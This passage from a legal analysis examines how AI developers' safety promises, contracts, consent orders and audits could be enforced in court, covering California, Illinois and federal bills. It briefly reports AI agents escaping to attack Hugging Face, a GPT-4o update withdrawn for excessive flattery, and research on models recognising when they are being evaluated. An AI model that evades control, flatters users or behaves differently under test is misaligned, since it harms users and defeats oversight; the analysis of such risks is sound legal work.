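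On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations as parts of the model's safety training "degrade". A court would probably admit the post because it describes a weakness rather than a measure to fix it. OpenAI did not say when it discovered the weakness, so the parents would have to establish that from internal records. Altman's apology raises a similar question of admissibility, because admitting a past failure is not a measure to prevent future harm.

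### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may soon make it easier for European claimants to succeed. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. In claims for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of certain kinds of property or data, the claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

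Getting evidence is often the hardest part of such a case because the manufacturer holds it. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

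The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant has shown a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

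A voluntary safety framework is not a mandatory requirement, so breaching it does not create a presumption. It can still affect the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, particularly if the developer advertised it. Published documents also help a claimant request the right evidence. For example, a family that reads about a test of long conversations in a system card can request the full results of that test. Without the card, the family might make a vague request that the court would refuse.

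Kierans and colleagues worried that claimants would lose access to such records when the EU abandoned a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. The new product rules fill part of that gap, but only natural persons can claim under them, so a business such as Hugging Face could not use them to sue over an attack by AI agents.

### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

The Raines built their case from documents that OpenAI did not have to publish, so a company's lawyers may advise it to publish less.

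Not publishing a safety framework would help a developer less in a negligence case than in a deception case. A developer without a framework can still be negligent, and the injured person can point to competitors' frameworks to show which precautions were feasible. A developer's silence about a danger also does not make it unforeseeable if the rest of the industry has been writing about it for years. Careful documentation can also help the defence. Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability.

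Voluntary undertakings are different because the promise itself can create the duty. Courts have limited the resulting liability by requiring increased risk or reliance, and by reading undertakings narrowly. New York's treatment of internal rules goes further, protecting companies that set themselves a higher standard than the law requires. But a plaintiff there may lose the best available evidence of what a careful developer would do.

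The more troubling incentive is for companies to monitor users less. OpenAI faces the Tumbler Ridge suits largely because it monitored conversations and people reviewed the account. A company that never monitored would have no flagged account or overruled recommendation for a plaintiff to find. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. If companies had to report only the threats they found, they would still have a reason to monitor less, so the law would also have to require monitoring, which would reduce users' privacy.

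## Promises made to governments, founders and customers

The rule on voluntary undertakings helps only people who suffer physical harm, and only if the developer was careless. By contrast, a company that breaks a contract is normally liable even if it was careful, and the other party can claim for purely financial loss. The main difficulty is showing that a safety commitment is a contract.

### What makes a promise binding

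A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for what it gets. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them. A developer that announces it will delay any dangerous model has asked for nothing in return, so American courts generally treat the announcement like a promise to make a gift and do not enforce it.

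A public announcement can be an offer if it invites people to do something. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), an English court made a company pay the £100 it had promised in an advertisement to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Many AI developers run bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report security flaws. A researcher who finds a qualifying flaw and follows the rules has probably accepted an offer and can sue for the reward. Safety frameworks rarely contain such an invitation.

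If a promise lacks consideration, a claimant can try promissory estoppel, which makes some promises binding because somebody relied on them. California requires a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a resulting loss. Suppose a developer promises a small testing firm access to its next model, the firm spends $2 million hiring engineers to test it, and the developer cancels. The firm could probably recover the money it wasted, though perhaps not the profit it hoped to make. A researcher who left a university to join OpenAI's safety team because of the company's pledge to give the team 20% of its computing power would have a better claim to reliance than any ChatGPT subscriber. But he would have trouble proving a loss if OpenAI paid him more than the university did.

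*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) suggests that a promise may have to be made directly to the person who sues over it. A woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. She alleged that a Yahoo executive promised her by telephone to have them taken down, and that nothing happened for about two months. A federal appeals court held that the statute protecting websites from liability for users' posts blocked her claim that Yahoo had been careless in carrying out something it had volunteered to do. The court let her pursue promissory estoppel because she alleged a promise made directly to her. It added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough.

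The people whom safety commitments are supposed to protect are usually not parties to any agreement. In California, an outsider can enforce a contract only if benefiting people like them was a motivating purpose of the parties, and if letting them sue fits the contract's aims and what the parties reasonably expected. Courts are particularly reluctant to allow these suits when one of the parties is a government. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money in return for promising to train and employ unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. When the jobs did not appear, residents sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled against them because the government had paid for a public benefit without giving each resident a right to sue.

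### Pledges to governments

The 2023 White House pledges fail this test at almost every step, though some of the language sounds firm. The White House described them as "commitments that companies are making" and said the companies had "chosen to undertake" them immediately, but it also called them voluntary and promised nothing in exchange. The companies said only that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

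Many of the terms are also too vague to enforce. The companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but a court could not determine how much empowerment is enough. The scope also depends on when a company signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 limited their pledges to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the eight that joined in September limited theirs to models more powerful than each company's own best. A claimant would therefore have to prove which models a pledge covered before arguing that the company had broken it.

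At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Although this deadline was specific, several companies missed it without any legal consequence. The summit document calls these promises "voluntary commitments", and the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

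Leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House accord of September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported two descriptions of it: a "joint commitment" to "robust internal controls", which sounds like an agreement, and a "statement of principles", which does not. According to NDTV Profit, President Trump called it "morally binding", which comes close to conceding that it is not legally binding.

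The word "joint" matters legally because, if six companies exchange promises, each promise can be consideration for the others, and the government would not have to give anything. In theory, Anthropic could then sue Meta for having poor internal controls, but a court would almost certainly find that companies signing a voluntary statement of principles did not intend to create rights against each other. The realistic legal risk in all of these pledges is still a deception claim by the FTC or a state.

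### Could a compliance score prove a breach?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the companies had kept the 2023 pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described.

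The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17% (8 of the 48 available points), and 11 companies got none.

These scores cannot prove that anyone broke a pledge. A zero means the search found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights very well has a good reason not to describe how. Some zeros also belong to companies that, as Wang and colleagues point out, largely do not develop models. High scores may overstate compliance because they depend on what companies wrote about themselves.

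The study would be more useful to an investigator deciding what to ask for. If a company promised the White House that it would guard its model weights but has published nothing about how it does so, an obvious next step is to subpoena its access logs. Unlike the study's score, those logs could prove that the company made a false statement.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California is much closer to an ordinary contract. The company began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Rob Bonta in California and Kathy Jennings in Delaware could have opposed the plan. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI made a list of promises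 and Bonta agreed not to object. That exchange looks like consideration, and the list begins "It is therefore agreed".

The main safety terms are:

- The new company's charter must require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.
- The Safety and Security Committee must belong to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over its safety-related actions.
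- The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release altogether, even if a model is within the risk thresholds that would normally allow release.
- OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

Jennings obtained similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes them as a condition of her "Statement of No Objection", which is less obviously a contract because only one side issued it. But Jennings also has power over OpenAI because Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". She told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

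Several of the California terms are weaker than they look. The committee has the authority to stop a release but no duty to use it, so OpenAI would not break that term if the committee saw a serious danger and did nothing. The term about directors concerns the charter's contents. If a director put revenue first in a safety decision, Bonta would have to argue that this violated the charter or the director's duties to the nonprofit, and would need evidence of the director's motives. The promise about teenagers sets no minimum, so almost any new safeguard would satisfy it.

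Critics interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* were more worried about independence, because the same people can sit on both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

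The procedural terms would be easier to enforce. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring at least one more director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. A judge could check this by comparing the member lists of the nonprofit's and the company's boards. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet designated such a director. The deadline fell in late October.

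Only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement. They agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve any dispute and that neither could end the agreement without the other's consent. A Californian who tried to enforce it would probably lose for the same reason as the residents in *Martinez*. The parties also wrote that its terms apply only to them.

The agreement contains no penalty clause. Since a state rarely loses money when a company neglects its safety committee, the natural remedy would be an order to do what OpenAI promised. Bonta would have a stronger argument if OpenAI had misdescribed its safety oversight, because he made his decision not to object conditional on the accuracy of the information the company gave him. A court would still hesitate to undo a restructuring after investors had relied on it for a year.

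### Have the states invoked the agreements?

Neither attorney general has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the 2025 agreements over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta served a subpoena on the company around the end of September 2026. His announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents but does not mention the agreement. The title page of his November lawsuit lists no contract claim either. Delaware has also served an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

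Bonta's choice is understandable because the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the agreement, provides for civil penalties. He has also lost nothing by waiting, because the parties reserved their rights in any other litigation.

OpenAI agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before their regular meetings, a term that may become relevant to the dispute over whether it has cooperated with his investigation. If OpenAI was as unforthcoming before those meetings as Bonta says it was in answering his subpoenas, he could claim a breach without having to prove anything about how its agents escaped.

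OpenAI would struggle to dismiss the documents as statements of goodwill, because its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has called them agreements. In April 2026 Kwon asked both attorneys general in writing to investigate Elon Musk. Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that Kwon accused Musk of trying to interfere with the "October Agreements".

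### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised to keep it a nonprofit and then used his money to build a business. His claims at trial were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding and abetting the breach.

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The claim suits a founder because it does not require a signed contract, but the founder must prove that the gift came with a restriction. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations carried no commitment that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused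 to block the restructuring before trial and treated the question of whether the founders' emails had created a contract or a trust as too close to call.

Nobody has answered that question. After a three-week trial in Oakland and about 90 minutes of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Musk had wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring reversed.

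Musk's claims failed because he sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk first sued in a state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed the federal one in August. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates: the charitable trust claim failed if the harm came before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim failed if it came before August 2022. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the jury found that he knew about the conduct by 2021.

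Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Later in the summer, IBTimes Australia reported on a separate appeal by his company xAI over alleged theft of trade secrets.

The verdict therefore does not settle whether a founding promise can bind an AI developer. It does show the risk of waiting to sue while a company gradually abandons a promise. California generally allows four years to sue on a written contract and two on an oral one, and that period may start with the first few changes, even if the claimant tolerated them. The case also suggests that the attorneys general are better placed than donors to protect a charity's mission, since they can demand records and do not have to prove what the founders told each other a decade ago.

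### Safety terms in customer contracts

Customers give something in exchange for a developer's promises, because they pay. But developers write the standard terms and use them mostly to limit what they owe. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI provided its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Contracts also commonly include a clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement. A subscriber who wants to enforce a safety framework that the contract doesn't mention then has to explain why it counts.

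A large customer can negotiate safety terms into its contract. A hospital might require the developer to follow its own safety framework, report incidents within 48 hours and let the hospital's experts inspect test results. The contract should specify which version of the framework applies. If it refers to the framework "as amended from time to time", the developer can remove a safeguard from the framework and still comply with the contract.

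The hospital may also have trouble recovering damages. Suppose the developer promised to test every update for dangerous medical advice but released one untested. If no patient was hurt and the hospital lost no money, the hospital would win the case but recover almost nothing. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a sum the developer will owe, such as $50,000 for each untested update. California courts normally enforce such a clause between businesses unless the amount was unreasonable when they signed the contract.

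When the federal government is the customer, it can also sue under the False Claims Act. A contractor that gets paid by knowingly misrepresenting its compliance with an important requirement owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A developer that sells models to the Pentagon and promises specific safety tests in the contract would run the same risk if it skipped the tests and billed the government anyway.

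### Settlements and consent orders

A promise made to end an investigation can be the most dangerous kind to break. How dangerous depends on its legal form.

| Form of promise | How the government enforces it | Likely consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A contract, such as California's agreement with OpenAI | It sues for breach | An order to perform, or damages if it can show a loss |
| An assurance of voluntary compliance under Texas consumer law | It sues under the consumer statute, and the breach is initial evidence of a violation | Civil penalties under the statute |
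| An FTC consent order | It sues in federal court for violation of the order | More than $50,000 for each violation |
| A consent judgment, which a judge has approved | It asks the same judge to find the company in contempt | Fines, which can grow daily until the company complies |

Texas has already used an assurance against an AI company. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024 Pieces settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty, and agreed to explain how it calculates such figures if it advertises them. If it breaks that promise, Texas can begin its next case by showing the breach rather than by proving that hospitals were misled.

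The FTC's orders have cost technology companies far more. Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019. In 2022, Twitter paid $150 million over allegations that it had violated a 2011 order by targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security.

An order must be specific to have this effect. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because the order did not tell the company what to do and a court could not fairly punish the company for disobeying it. The same objection would apply to an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents "appropriately". But a judge could enforce an order requiring a named team to review every alert about an agent's internet access within an hour, and to suspend the test if it misses that deadline.

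## What certificates and audits prove, and how they are challenged

An outside auditor often checks whether a company obeys an order like that. If someone later sues the company over an injury or a misleading advertisement, it will want to show the court that it passed the audit. How much this helps depends on what the auditor examined and how much legal weight the result carries.

### Evidence, presumption or safe harbour

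*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI certification, describes a hypothetical case in which an outside body certifies a developer's software for self-driving vehicles. A company that buys the software for its fleet notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian's family sues both companies.

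The law could treat the certificate simply as evidence. The developer would tell the jury that careful companies seek certificates, the family would answer that the certifier missed an obvious fault, and the jury would decide.

The law could instead create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took care, which the court would accept until the other side disproved it. The EU's presumption of conformity for harmonised standards works this way. In a negligence case, such a presumption would add less than it seems to, because the family has to prove carelessness anyway. It would matter more if another rule had shifted the burden to the developer, such as California's presumption of negligence against a company that injures someone by breaking a safety statute.

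A safe harbour is much stronger. Once the developer proved that it met the conditions, the family would lose, even with good evidence that the developer was careless.

A law can offer a safe harbour without requiring an outside certificate. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would as introduced protect a developer from liability for certain catastrophes, such as a chemical attack that its model made possible and that killed 100 people. The developer would need to have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model and published a transparency report. It would then lose the protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice. Under the bill, that agreement could have defeated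 a lawsuit, whereas in Europe it is only evidence of compliance.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, also began as a safe harbour, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified at the time of an injury, anyone sued over the injury would have a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

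The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the pedestrian's family could then recover from neither company. The bill's only penalty was that the certifier might lose its designation. The committee also thought fleet companies would have a reason not to look for faults, because a company that knew of none could hardly have caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards.

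The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the defence was unnecessary. If a certifier set good standards, a developer could already tell a court that it had followed them, so the defence would make the most difference when the standards were bad.

Technology trade groups also opposed the bill, despite the protection it offered the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, that the Attorney General's office was the wrong place for technical judgements, and that the bill kept industry out of the certifying bodies. TechNet, another trade group, wanted the state to use established standards organisations such as ISO.

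The plaintiffs' lawyers made the strongest of these arguments, but without a legal reward, many developers may not seek certification. It was voluntary under the bill, and a demanding audit is expensive and may uncover embarrassing faults.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The presumption was weak, because a plaintiff could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. It also protected only developers, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the fleet company as usual. It would not have affected a strict liability claim, which does not depend on whether the developer took care.

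Later drafts omitted even this presumption, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the final text on 9 September 2026.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in an injury case | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Anyone sued over the certified product |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of due care | The developer |
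| Signed in September 2026 | Evidence that is relevant but not conclusive | Either side |

Under the final wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit "has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. The wording does not require the developer to have passed the audit, so a plaintiff could cite one that found serious faults, especially if the developer ignored them.

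The clause changes little, because California courts would probably have treated an audit that way without it. It also applies only to audits under standards that the state's Government Operations Agency has identified, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria. A certificate under any other standard would be admissible only under the ordinary rules of evidence.

The act does not require anyone to undergo an audit. What remains of the original bill is mostly a system for recognising "independent verification organisations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, had told the Senate committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers under the original version, which is a reason to treat its enthusiasm for the model with some caution.

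### Registering the auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. Trade groups opposing it had called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter, and complained that the field had no comprehensive audit standards or rules of professional conduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the letter and suggests that this gap, rather than a lack of interest, explained why California had never required independent AI audits.

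AB 1405 regulates the conduct of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that the act covers, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must give the client a signed report and avoid financial or business ties that could impair their judgement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

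An earlier draft of the act would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer after auditing it still has a reason to be lenient.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two acts were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but supported the direction.

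### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the other two states' laws. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls.

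The report must cover whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

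Passing an audit does not give a developer immunity. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives private citizens no right to sue under the act but preserves their rights under other laws. An injured person could therefore sue for negligence and cite the audit report. If the auditor warned that nobody was reviewing security alerts and the developer did nothing for six months, the report would be strong evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

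Redactions will limit its usefulness to outsiders. The same text exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests, but the exemption does not stop a plaintiff in a lawsuit from asking the court to order their disclosure.

The Illinois act does not ask the auditor whether the framework itself is any good.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill in June 2026 under which large developers would hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as the developer's compliance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A federal centre would license the verifiers, review their results and refer suspected violations to the Attorney General.

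In July the two representatives turned part of that draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill is called the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Fathom (2026) praised it for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and for letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. Fathom also wanted the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

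A top OpenAI executive endorsed independent reviews of this kind in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The White House accord also calls for an outside auditor, but the accord is not enforceable.

Certifying that something is "adequate" is much more demanding than certifying that it is "compliant". Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a 1% chance of a serious failure is acceptable. In court, a developer could call an auditor's favourable conclusion an honest expert opinion, and a plaintiff could bring another expert to contradict it.

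### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Until these laws take effect, the certificate customers are most likely to see is one under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which ISO published in December 2023. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and in many countries a national accreditation body checks that these bodies are competent.

To obtain a certificate, an organisation:

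1. decides which parts of its business the management system covers
2. writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems
3. chooses controls from a list in the standard, and explains why it has left any out
4. audits itself and has its managers review the results
5. lets the certifier examine its documents, interview staff and check a sample of its records

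The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. It is evidence that, when the certifier visited, the organisation had a system for managing AI risks and was generally using it. If a plaintiff claims, for example, that nobody at the company was responsible for assessing risks to users, the records behind the certificate may disprove this.

ISO 42001 contains no test that a model must pass and sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate under the standard. If it advertised Claude as an "ISO 42001-certified model", it would mislead customers, because the certificate applies to the organisation, not the model.

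### Wrong product, old version

An opponent will first compare the scope of the certificate with whatever caused the harm. If a developer certified the service it sells to businesses but not its free chatbot, and the chatbot hurt someone, the certificate would be close to irrelevant. The Senate committee noted that the original SB 813 left unclear whether certifiers would approve developers, their products or both, and that a certifier with a plan for one part of the market could approve products in another.

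Even a certificate for the right product can be out of date. Developers can change a model's training, hidden instructions and filters without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users excessively. A test from early April would have been a poor guide to the model's behavior at the end of the month.

The developer can answer that the change had nothing to do with the failure. If the change only improved the model's French, a test of its English medical advice is probably still useful. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have required certifiers to specify which updates needed a new certificate, and private contracts could sensibly do the same. Without such a rule, the parties would need experts to compare the two versions, which is possible only if the developer kept the old one.

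### Auditors who depend on the developer

In most of these systems, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois text forbids either from having a financial interest in the other, and both Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer.

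There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally the factories chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

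Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. Its June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, suggests government money or a shared fund so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Neither California nor Illinois adopted this. A plaintiff's lawyer will therefore ask an auditor how much of its income comes from the developer and whether it has ever given a client a failing result. The answers can make a jury trust the report less, even though they do not prove it wrong.

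### What the auditor could see

An auditor who can only send questions to a finished model learns less than one who can also read internal test results and interview staff. The Illinois text requires the developer to provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. However, the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

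These restrictions are meant to keep a developer's security plans from thieves, who could do a great deal of damage with them. But the restrictions create a problem for the developer if it later relies on the audit in court. The other side will ask how the auditor reached its conclusion, and an auditor without notes may have to answer from memory two years later.

Anthropic's proposal would let evaluators publish most criticisms, including complaints about how the developer treated them during the review. That would help courts as well as the public, because a judge could see whether an auditor that reported "no problems found" had looked thoroughly or had been denied access.

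### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an auditor asks a model 300 times for help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every time. The developer then advertises "no failures in 300 independent tests". The statement is true, but it does not mean the model never fails.

Let p be the true chance that the model fails on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is:

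(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time. They call it the 95% upper bound. To find it, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. A model that fails once in every 100 attempts on average would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but this test cannot rule out a rate of 1%.

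A 1% failure rate would be serious for a popular product. If users made a million such requests, the model would comply with about 10,000 of them. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditor would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in 100,000. Pieces Technologies, the company that settled with Texas, had advertised roughly that error rate for its medical summaries.

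The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and asked each ten times, the 300 runs might provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, which would raise the bound to about 10%. Real attackers will also try methods the auditor never thought of, and the bound doesn't cover those, however many clean runs the auditor records.

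A plaintiff cannot use this calculation to prove that the model was dangerous, because the bound is a limit on what the test could detect, not an estimate of the failure rate. The calculation is mainly useful for challenging exaggerated advertising. A developer with 300 clean runs has a reasonable basis for claiming that failures are uncommon, but not that its safeguards block "virtually every" attack.

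### Models that recognise a test

All of these arguments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Regulators saw that assumption fail with Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, so their test results, though accurate, were useless as evidence about normal driving.

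Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it, so a plaintiff would need further evidence, such as logs showing that the model refused a type of request in tests but accepted it from customers.

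The developer's knowledge will often be decisive. If its researchers had found that a model behaved more cautiously when a prompt looked like a test, the developer could not honestly present the model's test scores as a guide to normal behaviour without mentioning that finding. Relying on the scores would be easier to defend if nobody had found any sign of this behaviour.

### Outside reports on the July attack

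The investigations of OpenAI's July incident show how one outside report can help both sides. On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack, as did OpenAI. The outside reports were investigations of a particular event rather than audits against a fixed standard, but a court would face similar questions about them.

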